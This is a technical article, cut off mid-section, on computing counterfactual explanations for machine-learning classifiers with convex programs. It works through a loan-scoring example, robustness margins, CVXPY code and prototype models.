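# Computing counterfactual explanations with convex optimisation

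## Counterfactual explanations and convex programs

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for a model to decide it differently. The model is usually a machine-learning model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to accept or reject. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions under European data protection law. In their example, a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They intended the explanation to help the person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before applying again. None of these uses requires the bank to explain how its model works inside, which for a modern neural network can involve millions of interacting variables.

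The word "counterfactual" also names the changed input, a version x' of the original input x that the model assigns to a target class y', ideally as close to x as possible. A rejected applicant usually has many counterfactuals, and the closest is not always the most useful. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering people several different ones. Most methods still start from the closest, because finding the smallest change that flips the decision is an optimisation problem with a definite answer.

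### A loan model and a distance

Suppose a bank's model looks at two features, yearly income and debt, both in thousands, and computes

score = 0.1·income − 0.2·debt − 4.

The model accepts an application if the score is at least 0. An applicant with income 40 and debt 10 scores 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so the model rejects her. Her counterfactuals are the pairs of income and debt that score at least 0, and which one is closest depends on how the bank measures distance.

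Most of the literature uses one of two distances. The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared feature changes, and minimising it tends to spread the change over many features. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and minimising it tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate. Wachter and colleagues recommended a weighted Manhattan distance that divides each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies across the data set.

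The weights can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes would bring a student's prediction to the mean. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the unweighted squared Euclidean distance produced a counterfactual grade average of 8.4, far above the maximum on a four-point scale, because it treated a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one exam point. When the researchers normalised each feature by its standard deviation, the same student's counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

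### The penalised form

Wachter and colleagues folded the two aims, reaching the target and staying close, into one objective. In the notation of later work it reads

minimise over x': ℓ(h(x'), y') + C·θ(x', x).

In this penalised form, h is the model, ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction departs from the target, θ is the distance, and the constant C > 0 sets the weight on distance from x. The 2017 version weights the loss instead, by a factor λ that the search raises step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target, so C corresponds to 1/λ. The form suits almost any model. The optimisers that train neural networks can be used if the model is differentiable, and a search that only queries the model's outputs can be used if it is not. Because such searches can get stuck in local minima, points better than all their neighbours but not the best overall, Wachter and colleagues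 restarted theirs from random positions and kept the best result.

What the penalised form does not guarantee is that x' is a counterfactual at all. The loan model shows this exactly. Take the squared score as the loss, so that the search aims at the boundary value 0, and the squared Euclidean distance as θ. The cheapest way to raise the score is to move along the vector of the model's weights, w = (0.1, −0.2), so write x' = x + t·w. Each unit of t adds 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 to the score, and the objective becomes

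(−2 + 0.05t)² + 0.05·C·t².

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 2/(0.05 + C), and the score at the minimum is

−2C/(0.05 + C).

That number is negative for every C > 0. With C = 1 the applicant ends up at −1.90, with C = 0.01 at −0.33 and with C = 0.001 at −0.04, and the model rejects her each time. The squared loss is flat at its minimum, so a small step back towards x from near the boundary reduces the distance but barely increases the loss.

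An obvious fix is to set the target score beyond the boundary, say at 1. The minimum then has the score −2 + 0.15/(0.05 + C), which reaches 0 only if C ≤ 0.025. A larger C still leaves the applicant rejected, and a smaller one makes the change longer than necessary. At C = 0.01, for example, the score is 0.5 and the change is 25 per cent too long. The limit on C also varies between applicants, and one who starts at −4 needs C ≤ 0.0125. A loss with a kink at the boundary, such as max(0, −score), works better because every sufficiently small C puts the minimum exactly on the boundary, but how small C must be still depends on the applicant.

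The law school experiment in the 2017 paper targeted a numerical prediction, so an approximate match was enough, and raising λ makes the match as close as desired. An approximate match may not be enough when the prediction has to cross an accept-or-reject threshold. In *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) objected that the penalised form does not guarantee a valid result.

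### The constrained form

The alternative is to make the target class a condition of entry:

minimise over x': θ(x', x) subject to h(x') = y'.

This is the constrained form, and h(x') = y' is the class constraint. For the loan applicant, it means minimising the distance from (40, 10) over all (income, debt) pairs with 0.1·income − 0.2·debt − 4 ≥ 0. The constraint excludes every point outside the target class, however close it is, so the objective doesn't need C to trade off distance against class membership.

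If the model does not count boundary points as members of the target class, the constraint is a strict inequality, g(x') < 0, and no closest point exists, because there is always another valid point nearer to the boundary. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, therefore require g(x') + ε ≤ 0 for a small constant ε > 0, and report that replacing < by ≤ often works in practice. The loan model accepts a score of exactly 0, so it needs no ε.

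The constrained form requires access to the model. A solver needs "h(x') = y'" written as inequalities in x', and those inequalities contain the model's coefficients, here 0.1, −0.2 and −4. An outsider who can only submit applications and read the replies can check whether a given point satisfies the constraint, but has no description of the whole accepted region to give to a solver. The constrained form therefore suits the bank, or an auditor who holds the model. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, call it superior to black-box modelling, provided the model is accessible.

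Both forms remain in use. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, define a counterfactual using the constrained form and give the penalised form as an alternative, for which gradient methods are still extremely popular. They add that existing methods usually return a point in the target class without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

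### Convexity

The closest point that satisfies the class constraint can be hard to find, but for some models it is easy because the optimisation problem is convex.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Half-planes, discs and solid triangles are convex, while a ring is not, and neither is a pair of separate discs. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, that is, if

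f(a·u + (1 − a)·v) ≤ a·f(u) + (1 − a)·f(v)

for all u and v and every a between 0 and 1. The Manhattan distance and the squared Euclidean distance are both convex functions of x'. A convex program is the minimisation of a convex function over a convex set.

In a convex program, every local optimum is also a global optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this by contradiction in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose u is the best feasible point (one that satisfies all the constraints) in its neighbourhood, but another feasible point v has a lower objective value. The feasible set is convex, so the whole segment from u to v is feasible. The objective is convex, so its value at any point on the segment beyond u is at most a weighted average of its values at u and v, and therefore lower than its value at u. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to u, which contradicts the assumption that u is the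 best point in its neighbourhood.

When a solver can no longer improve its answer to a convex program, it has found the global optimum, so random restarts are unnecessary. For non-convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a choice between local methods, which are fast but don't show how far their answer is from the optimum, and global methods, which find the optimum but in the worst case take exponentially longer as the problem grows. A convex program also has a unique answer if it uses the squared Euclidean distance, while several counterfactuals can tie under the Manhattan distance.

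For any model, the constrained form is a convex program if the distance is convex and the region of the target class is a convex set. The loan model meets these conditions. If two applications both score at least 0, any weighted average of them scores the same weighted average of their scores, which is also at least 0, so the accepted region is convex. It is a half-plane.

The convexity test applies to the target class, not to the model as a whole. For example, a quality-control model might accept parts whose two measurements fall inside a disc. Finding the closest accepted version of a rejected part is then a convex problem, but finding the closest rejected version of an accepted part is not, because the region outside a disc is not convex.

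One usually shows that a region is convex by describing it with inequalities g(x') ≤ 0 in which every g is a convex function. This is sufficient because the points where a convex function stays at or below a given level form a convex set, and so does the overlap of several convex sets. It is not necessary, because a convex region can also be described with functions that are not convex. Suppose the bank's software turned the score into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), and accepted at 0.5 or more. The constraint function written with this probability is not convex, but the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0, so the accepted region is the same half-plane as before. Solvers need a convex description as well as a convex region, and much of the work for each kind of model is finding one.

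### Kinds of convex program and what they cost

Convex programs come in families, each a special case of the next. In the table, n is the number of variables and m the number of constraints. A quadratic function is convex if its matrix is positive semidefinite, which means the function curves upwards or stays flat in every direction.

| Program | Objective | Constraints | Computing time, roughly proportional to |
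|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program (LP) | linear | linear | n²m, if m ≥ n |
| Quadratic program (QP) | convex quadratic | linear | the larger of n³ and n²m |
| Convex quadratically constrained program (QCQP) | convex quadratic | convex quadratic | the larger of n³ and n²m |
| Semidefinite program (SDP) | linear | a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must be positive semidefinite | at least n³, usually with a much larger n |

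The LP figure comes from Boyd and Vandenberghe. The next two rows follow from their estimate for general convex problems, which is the largest of n³, n²m and the number of operations needed to evaluate the functions and their first and second derivatives. They call linear programming "a mature technology" and convex optimisation "almost a technology".

The choice of distance often determines the type of convex program needed for a counterfactual. When the target class has flat boundaries, the Manhattan distance leads to a linear program (LP) and the squared Euclidean distance to a quadratic program (QP). Artelt and Hammer use a semidefinite program for certain models with a single curved boundary. Its unknowns include a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per feature, which adds 1,275 unknowns for a model with 50 features. The solving time still grows only polynomially, but solving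 can be slow for models with hundreds of features.

A quadratic constraint keeps the problem convex only if its matrix is positive semidefinite. Without that condition, a QCQP is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists.

### Where the approach came from

André Artelt and Barbara Hammer, of Bielefeld University, began with prototype models, which give an input the label of the nearest of a few labelled representative points, in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models* (2019). In a survey of November 2019, they extended the constrained form to regression models, Gaussian classifiers and others, and in papers of 2020 and 2021 they added ways to keep the counterfactuals realistic. In the 2020 paper, they name three advantages of the convex version: it can be solved efficiently, it is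 easy to check whether a counterfactual exists, and further convex constraints can be added without making the problem harder.

The evidence for efficiency comes from the first paper, in which Artelt and Hammer compared their programs with two general-purpose searches that use only the model's outputs. They tested three data sets and three kinds of prototype model. Their programs were between 1.5 and 158 times faster, and on average found closer counterfactuals in all nine combinations of data set and model. The gap was sometimes narrow (1.57 against 1.61) and sometimes wide. For one model of handwritten digits, the mean Manhattan distance was 4.40, against 11.63 and 21.34 for the two searches. These were small problems, with ten or fewer adjustable features, and neither general-purpose search used gradients. The results show the advantage of using the model's structure over searching with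 its outputs alone, and a comparison with gradient methods might well have been closer.

The same experiment shows why easy feasibility checks matter. For prototype models, one of the three types tested, the blind searches found no counterfactual in 5 to 60 per cent of cases. Yet one always exists, since the model assigns any prototype of the target class to that class. The searches' output gave no way to tell these failures from cases with no solution. A solver for convex programs can distinguish the two, up to numerical precision, because it either returns the closest point that satisfies the constraints or establishes that no such point exists.

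The bank can add constraints, but they must be convex for the problem to remain a convex program. For example, it could require that the applicant's debt fall by no more than 5. This adds one linear inequality and very little computation, though working out such rules by hand takes time and knowledge of the domain. A rule that she may change only one of her two features breaks convexity, because the points (50, 10) and (40, 5) both obey it while their midpoint (45, 7.5) changes both features. In a lighting design example from Boyd and Vandenberghe, the problem stays easy to solve with a cap on the share of power that any ten lamps may draw, but becomes extremely difficult with a cap on how many lamps may be on. Even a convex constraint can move a problem into a family that takes more computation to solve, as when a quadratic rule turns an LP into a QCQP.

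### Why the closest counterfactual can look like an attack

The closest counterfactual can be a poor explanation, even when it is computed exactly and quickly. It may be an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, typically an image with changes too faint to see. Wachter and colleagues described the smallest change that flips a classification as "a counterfactual by a different name". This can happen even with a linear score. Suppose 10,000 features each have a weight of 0.1 and the score is −2, as it is for the loan applicant. Raising every feature by 0.002 adds 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 2 and flips the decision. This imperceptible change is the closest counterfactual under the Euclidean distance, so an exact solver will return it. Artelt and Hammer encountered this problem in 2019, and compressed their digit images to ten dimensions partly because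 tiny perturbations of the original pixels were enough to change the class.

Researchers disagree on whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that they are formally equivalent and differ only in what the changed features mean to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, finds formal differences in how much closeness to the original input matters and in the relation to the true label. The model must misclassify an adversarial example, whereas a rejected loan applicant's counterfactual may be someone the bank is right to accept. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes them by their aims, since adversarial examples seek imperceptible changes while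 counterfactual explanations seek sparse ones. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on the distance between their solutions when they are not.

Freiesleben's point about the true label is the most useful for the computation. The class constraint depends only on the model's output, so it allows any point the model assigns to the target class, including combinations of features that no real applicant could have. Excluding those combinations requires a further plausibility constraint, which makes x' resemble a real case of its kind.

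## Linear models: one program gives the exact answer

A linear model compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, as the loan model does. The inputs it accepts form a half-space (a half-plane generalised to any number of features), which is convex. The closest counterfactual can therefore be found with one linear or quadratic program, or with a formula in the simplest cases. Most of the effort goes into choosing the distance and keeping the counterfactual valid after rounding or model retraining.

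### Class constraints for classifiers

Linear support vector machines, linear discriminant analysis, perceptrons and logistic regression learn their weights in different ways, but all end up with the same decision rule, h(x) = sign(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Linear discriminant analysis belongs here because it models every class as a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, so the quadratic terms cancel when it compares two classes. With the classes labelled −1 and 1, the model assigns x' to the target class y' exactly when

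y'·(w·x' + b) > 0.

This is the whole class constraint, one linear inequality in x'.

Logistic regression turns the score s = w·x + b into the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), as the bank's software did in the first section, but a bank may demand more than an even chance of repayment. The requirement p ≥ t looks non-linear, but it rearranges step by step:

1 + exp(−s) ≤ 1/t
exp(−s) ≤ (1 − t)/t
s ≥ log(t/(1 − t)).

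So the required probability only moves the threshold, from 0 at t = 0.5 to log 4, or about 1.39, at t = 0.8. If the loan model were a logistic regression and the bank required a probability of 80 per cent, the applicant who scores −2 would have to gain 3.39 points instead of 2. The same step works for any model that passes a linear score through an increasing, invertible function, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*.

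Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. It gives each class k its own score s_k = w_k·x + b_k, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s_k) by the sum of all the exponentials, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The divisor is the same for every class and the exponential function is increasing, so target class i wins exactly when its score beats each rival's:

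(w_j − w_i)·x' + (b_j − b_i) < 0 for every rival class j.

With K classes, the target region is the intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, each given by a linear inequality comparing class i with one rival. Requiring a probability of at least t for class i combines all the rivals in one constraint, which is that the sum of exp(s_j − s_i) over the rivals j is at most 1/t − 1. This constraint is not linear, but a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, so the problem is still a convex program.

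Sometimes the person only wants to leave the current class and doesn't mind which class comes next. The region outside that class is usually not convex, so we solve one program for each of the other classes and keep the closest answer.

### Target values for regression models

A regression model predicts a number, so the constraint asks for a prediction near a requested value y'. For linear regression, f(x) = w·x + b, a tolerance δ gives |w·x' + b − y'| ≤ δ, which is two linear inequalities:

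w·x' + b − y' ≤ δ and −(w·x' + b − y') ≤ δ.

The feasible points lie between two parallel planes. If the person needs a prediction of at least y', one inequality is enough.

Poisson regression predicts counts, such as insurance claims per year, with f(x) = exp(w·x + b). Artelt and Hammer take logarithms and require |w·x' + b − log y'| ≤ δ. This constraint is also linear, but the tolerance applies to the logarithm of the prediction, so it is multiplicative, and the prediction may lie between y'·exp(−δ) and y'·exp(δ). With a target of 20 and δ = 0.1, that range is 18.1 to 22.1. A tolerance of 20 plus or minus 2 can be written as log 18 ≤ w·x' + b ≤ log 22, which is also linear.

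For exponential regression, which suits waiting times, Artelt and Hammer use f(x) = −1/(w·x + b) and derive the constraint |w·x' + b + 1/y'| ≤ δ. The tolerance δ applies to the reciprocal of the prediction, so the range of accepted predictions is not symmetric around the target. For a target of 20 minutes and δ = 0.01, it runs from 16.7 to 25 minutes. The tolerance must also stay below 1/y', which is 0.05 here. At 0.05 the range has no upper limit, and above 0.05 the constraint allows points where the formula gives a negative waiting time.

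### From distance to program

The weighted Manhattan distance is the sum of α_j·|x'_j − x_j| over the features, where α_j > 0 is the price of changing feature j by one unit. Absolute values are not linear, so the derivation gives each feature an auxiliary variable β_j that stands for its cost:

minimise β_1 + … + β_d
subject to α_j·(x'_j − x_j) ≤ β_j and −α_j·(x'_j − x_j) ≤ β_j for every feature j,
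and the class constraint.

The two inequalities force β_j to be at least α_j·|x'_j − x_j|. Minimising the objective makes β_j equal to that amount, so the sum of the β_j is the distance. The objective and constraints are now linear, and a model with d features needs an LP with 2d variables.

The squared Euclidean distance expands to x'·x' − 2x·x' + x·x. The last term does not depend on x', so dropping it and halving the rest leaves the objective ½x'·x' − x·x'. The matrix of this quadratic function is the identity, which is positive definite, so with linear class constraints the problem is a convex QP.

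For the loan applicant with income 40 and debt 10, the LP that weights changes in income and debt equally can be solved by hand. Raising income by one unit adds 0.1 to her score, while cutting debt by one unit adds 0.2. A change of total size c therefore adds at most 0.2c, and she needs 2 points, so every counterfactual requires a total change of at least 10. Cutting debt by 10 achieves this minimum, so the Manhattan counterfactual is income 40 and debt 0.

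Under the Euclidean distance the cheapest move is again along w, since any movement at right angles to w adds distance without changing the score. Setting the score of x' = x + t·w to zero gives the projection formula

x' = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²)·w,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Here ‖w‖² = 0.05, so t = 2/0.05 = 40 and x' = (40 + 4, 10 − 8). The Euclidean counterfactual is income 44 and debt 2.

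Otto and colleagues give a formula that covers both cases and every other distance based on a norm. The shortest change has length (points needed)/‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest score gain from a change of length 1.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Closest counterfactual (income, debt) | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | largest absolute weight, 0.2 | (40, 0) | 10 |
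| Euclidean | Euclidean length, 0.224 | (44, 2) | 8.94 |
| Largest single change | sum of absolute weights, 0.3 | (46.67, 3.33) | 6.67 |

The lengths are not comparable across rows, because each row measures length differently.

### What the distance decides

For a single linear boundary, there is always an optimal Manhattan answer that changes only one feature. That feature is the one with the largest |w_j|/α_j, which changes the score most per unit of weighted distance. With m linear inequalities in the class constraint, some optimal answer changes at most m features, because a linear program reaches its optimum at a corner of the feasible region. A softmax model with four classes has three such inequalities, so even with 50 features it has a closest counterfactual that changes at most three. In a two-class model, the Euclidean answer changes every feature with a non-zero weight, so with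 50 features a letter to the applicant may have to list up to 50 changes.

When several counterfactuals tie for the lowest cost, a solver may return one that changes more than one feature. If the bank sets the cost of a unit change at 0.5 for income and 1 for debt, changing either feature adds 0.2 points per unit of cost. The counterfactuals (60, 10) and (40, 0) then both cost 10, and so does every mixture of them, such as (50, 5). Some solvers return one of the first two, and others return a mixture, which changes both features. For a single boundary, Otto and colleagues show how to recover a one-feature answer by shifting the whole change onto one of the features involved.

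The formula also implies that the direction of the change does not depend on the person. Without further constraints, the loan model's Manhattan counterfactual for every rejected applicant is to cut debt, even for those who have none. An applicant with income 30 and debt 5 also scores −2 and would need a debt of −5. Limits on the features, covered in a later section, make the advice depend on the applicant's situation.

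In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) raise a fairness concern that under the Manhattan distance, two very similar people may receive explanations based on entirely different features. With one linear boundary and no other constraints, this can happen only when features tie, but it becomes a real possibility with several rival classes or limits on the features. For the Euclidean distance and a two-class linear model, they prove that adding standard Gaussian noise to an input with d features moves its counterfactual by an expected squared distance of d − 1. This distance grows with d because projecting onto the boundary removes only the noise along w. The noise in the other d − 1 directions remains, as part of the difference between the original and noisy inputs. The recommended change x' − x is more stable, because it still points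 along w and differs only in length.

The distance also affects how much the bank discloses. A Euclidean counterfactual lies on the boundary, and the change points along w, so one explanation reveals the model. From (40, 10) and (44, 2), an outsider can compute the direction (4, −8) and infer that the bank accepts when 4·income − 8·debt ≥ 160. Dividing by 40 gives the original rule. Otto and colleagues prove that one exact counterfactual reveals the boundary for any differentiable norm. For norms with corners, such as the Manhattan norm, their method normally needs one more query than there are features. A bank that wants to keep its linear model secret therefore has a reason to prefer the Manhattan distance, though an outsider who makes enough queries will still recover the model.

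### Units, weights and preprocessing

Changing a feature's units has the same effect as changing its weight in the distance. Suppose the bank keeps the same model and applicant but records income in tens of thousands instead of thousands. The model's weight on income becomes 1, changing income now gives the smaller unweighted Manhattan distance, and the counterfactual changes from (40, 0) to an income of 60,000 with unchanged debt.

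The usual remedy is to weight each feature by the inverse of its median absolute deviation (MAD), α_j = 1/MAD_j, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. MAD_j is the median, over the training data, of the absolute distance between feature j and its own median. Converting a feature to other units multiplies its MAD and any change in it by the same factor, so the units cancel, and a few extreme incomes barely affect a median. If the MAD were 12 for income and 4 for debt, both in thousands, raising income by 20 would give a weighted distance of 20/12 = 1.67 and cutting debt by 10 would give 10/4 = 2.5, so raising income would count as the smaller change.

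Computing these weights requires the training data. If more than half of the cases share one value, as with a count of past defaults that is mostly zero, the MAD is zero and the weight is undefined, so the modeller has to substitute another measure of spread. The MAD also does not measure how hard a feature is to change. For example, incomes may vary widely across applicants but still be hard for any one applicant to change.

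Many models do not see the raw features. A common first step standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Another, principal component analysis, replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation. Both are affine, meaning that they have the form z = Ax + a for a fixed matrix A and vector a. Substituting into the model's score gives

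w·(Ax' + a) + b = (Aᵀw)·x' + (w·a + b),

which is again linear in x'. The program can therefore search over the original features and measure the distance there, with Aᵀw as the weights and w·a + b as the constant.

Searching over z instead means measuring distance in z, so a different counterfactual may be closest. Suppose incomes have mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and debts have mean 8 and standard deviation 5. On standardised inputs, the loan model has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.6. The smallest Manhattan change is then to raise income by one standard deviation, to 60, whereas in thousands it was to clear the debt. Both answers are valid, so the modeller should choose the units deliberately. With principal components, many different inputs x' also share the same z, so a counterfactual in z does not identify a single input. The substituted program avoids this problem by returning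 the closest x'.

Non-linear preprocessing usually destroys convexity, so Artelt and Hammer consider only untransformed inputs in their derivations. But if the model uses the logarithm of income with a positive weight, for example, the score is a concave function of income, so requiring the score to exceed a threshold is still a convex constraint.

### Rounding and input errors

A closest counterfactual lies on the edge of the feasible region, so a small numerical error can make it invalid. Solvers satisfy constraints only up to a tolerance. With the constraint w·x' + b ≥ 0, a solver can return a point with a score of −0.0000004, which the model rejects. Requiring w·x' + b ≥ ε prevents this if ε, the small constant from the first section, is well above the solver's tolerance. It is therefore useful even when the model accepts a score of exactly 0. The effect of ε depends on the scale of the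 weights, because it moves the boundary by a Euclidean distance of ε/‖w‖.

Rounding for human readers is a bigger problem. An applicant with income 44 and debt 10 scores −1.6, and her Euclidean counterfactual is income 47.2 and debt 3.6. A letter that rounds to whole thousands would list 47 and 4, which scores 4.7 − 0.8 − 4 = −0.1, so she could meet both targets and be rejected again.

The cure is a margin matched to the error. Suppose the person ends up at x' + s instead of x', where the error s has Euclidean length at most r. The model must accept every such point:

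w·(x' + s) + b ≥ 0 for all s with ‖s‖ ≤ r.

The worst error points directly against w and lowers the score by r‖w‖. The infinitely many conditions therefore reduce to one,

w·x' + b ≥ r‖w‖.

*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) handles errors measured in another norm by replacing ‖w‖ with the dual norm. The right-hand side is a constant in either case, so the problem remains an LP or QP, as before. Rounding to whole thousands shifts each feature by at most 0.5, so the margin must be 0.5·(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The second applicant's counterfactual becomes (47.5, 3), which remains valid whether the income in the letter is rounded to 47 or 48. Protecting the first applicant's counterfactual against any error of Euclidean length 1 requires a score of 0.224. This moves it to income 44.4 and debt 1.1, exactly one unit further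 away than before.

The choice of r depends on how large the errors are likely to be. If each feature has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, Maragno and colleagues choose r so that the whole error falls inside the ball with a given probability. For a probability of 95 per cent, r is 2.45σ with two features and 6.6σ with 30. They call the approach conservative, and for a linear model it is far more cautious than necessary. Only the error along w affects the score, so r = 1.64σ is enough for 95 per cent, however many features there are.

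### Uncertain weights

Banks retrain their models, so the weights may have changed by the time a person has spent a year paying off debt. Jiang, Lan and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* that the bank might then be legally liable for its advice.

A margin against input errors does not protect against changes in the model's weights. The counterfactual (44.4, 1.1) tolerates any input error of length 1, but if retraining lowers the weight on income from 0.1 to 0.094, its score falls to about −0.04. Maragno and colleagues prove this in general by constructing, for any radius of input error and any radius of weight error, a counterfactual that withstands the first but not the second. An error in a weight is multiplied by the feature's value, so it changes the score most when that value is large.

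The derivation for weights mirrors the earlier one. Let the true weights be w + u, where u is unknown but has Euclidean length at most ρ. The worst u points against x' and lowers the score by ρ‖x'‖, so the constraint is

w·x' + b ≥ ρ‖x'‖.

The unknown x' now appears inside the norm, so this is a second-order cone constraint, named for the cone of points (z, s) that satisfy ‖z‖ ≤ s. It is convex because the norm is convex and the left side is linear, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. With ρ = 0.01, the loan applicant's Euclidean counterfactual moves from (44, 2) to about (44.5, 0), and the length of the change grows from 8.9 to 10.9. If ρ reaches ‖w‖ = 0.224, no combination of income and debt satisfies the constraint, because the weights could then all be zero. If the constant b is also uncertain, the same formula covers it once we add a feature that always equals 1.

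Mochaourab, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explanations for Private Support Vector Machines*, arrive at this constraint from a different direction. In their setting the owner of a support vector machine adds random noise to the weights before publishing them, to protect the people in the training data. A counterfactual computed from the published weights may not change the class under the true ones. Requiring it to do so with probability p gives, for a linear model, the cone constraint with

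ρ = λ√2·log(1/(2(1 − p))),

where λ is the scale of the noise. At p = 0.5 the protection vanishes, and at p = 0.9 it is about 2.3λ. The formula treats the noise as equally likely in every direction, which is only an approximation for the independent Laplace noise that the method adds to each weight.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) describes the search for such robust counterfactuals as non-convex even for linear models, but its problem is convex whenever the prediction loss is a convex function of the score, as the usual logistic loss is. The paper uses the penalised form and minimises the worst-case sum of the loss and a weighted Manhattan distance, which is convex because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Its algorithm solves 2d separate problems, one for each way of raising or lowering a single weight by the full allowance.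 Changing one weight is the worst case when the allowance limits the sum of the absolute changes. When the allowance limits their Euclidean length, the worst case spreads the change over all the weights, as the cone constraint shows, so the paper's claim of optimality does not carry over to that case.

In the constrained form, the case their algorithm covers can be solved with only one LP. The worst loss is ρ times the largest absolute feature value, so the class constraint becomes w·x' + b ≥ ρ·x'_j and w·x' + b ≥ −ρ·x'_j for every feature j.

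Kyaw and colleagues measured how far a gradient-based search falls short on a linear model. With logistic regression on German credit data and the limit on the sum of changes, ROAR, an earlier gradient method, reached objective values 21 to 100 per cent higher than their own method did. On a set of small-business loans the gap ranged from 63 to 2,500 per cent, though ROAR's results varied so much between applicants that a few failures probably account for much of the average.

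### Software

CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation, accepts a problem in nearly the form in which one writes it on paper and translates it for a solver. The loan example takes a few lines:

```
import cvxpy as cp
import numpy as np

x = np.array([40.0, 10.0])            # original input: income, debt
w, b = np.array([0.1, -0.2]), -4.0    # the model
alpha = np.array([1.0, 1.0])          # price of changing each feature
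eps = 1e-4                            # margin in the score

x_cf = cp.Variable(2)
constraints = [w @ x_cf + b >= eps]
distance = cp.norm1(cp.multiply(alpha, x_cf - x))

problem = cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(distance), constraints)
problem.solve()
print(problem.status, x_cf.value)
```

CVXPY introduces the auxiliary variables β_j itself. Replacing the distance with `cp.sum_squares(x_cf - x)` gives the QP. Replacing `eps` with `r * np.linalg.norm(w)` protects against input errors, and `rho * cp.norm(x_cf, 2)` protects against uncertain weights. As written, the program returns a debt of −0.0005, because clearing the debt falls slightly short of the required margin. With a lower limit of 0 on debt, income would rise by 0.001 instead. The final, rounded answer is worth running through the original model before anyone sees it.

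The Python toolbox *CEML* (Artelt, 2019) provides ready-made programs of this kind. It supports linear regression, softmax regression and linear discriminant analysis, among other models. According to its documentation, the convex programs use the Euclidean distance unless the user supplies Manhattan weights, accept affine preprocessing, and return nothing if no solution exists.

The CEML toolbox's current release in November 2026 was still version 0.7, from October 2023, which requires Python 3.8, a version that no longer receives security updates. In 2025 data from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, the only recent proposals to change the code came from a bot that updates dependencies. CEML remains useful as a reference implementation, but for a linear model, writing the dozen lines above is easier than maintaining an old Python installation.

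## Prototype models, nearest neighbours and decision trees: one program per region

A two-class linear model gives each class a single convex region. Prototype models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models usually don't, but their target regions are often unions of convex pieces. Finding the closest counterfactual then takes one convex program per piece:

1. List convex pieces R₁, …, R_m that together make up the region of the target class.
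2. For each piece, minimise θ(x', x) subject to x' lying in R_i.
3. Keep the closest of the answers, skipping any piece whose program is infeasible.

The closest answer across all the programs is globally optimal, because every valid counterfactual lies in at least one piece, and the program for that piece returns a point at least as close. Overlapping pieces cause some repeated work but no errors.

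The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) describes the problem for trees as a mixed-integer program in which the only integer choice is which piece to use, and there are few enough pieces to try them all. The programs are independent, so they can run in parallel. A prototype model may need three programs and a decision tree a few hundred, but a nearest-neighbour model can need billions, and for forests the number can grow exponentially with the number of trees. Some regions cannot be divided into a finite number of convex pieces. In the quality-control example from the first section, the rejected parts lie outside a disc. A convex piece that avoids the disc can touch its edge at one point at most, so no finite number of pieces can cover the region.

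### Prototype models with a shared metric

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) is a family of methods for training prototype models. The distance from an input x to a prototype p is

d(x, p) = (x − p)ᵀΩ(x − p).

The matrix Ω defines the model's distance metric. In generalised LVQ (GLVQ) it is the identity, which gives the squared Euclidean distance. Generalised matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns one Ω for all prototypes, so that some features and combinations of features count more than others.

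The nearest prototype to a counterfactual must carry the target label. Artelt and Hammer therefore solve one program for each target prototype p_i:

minimise θ(x', x) subject to d(x', p_i) + ε ≤ d(x', p_j) for every prototype p_j with another label.

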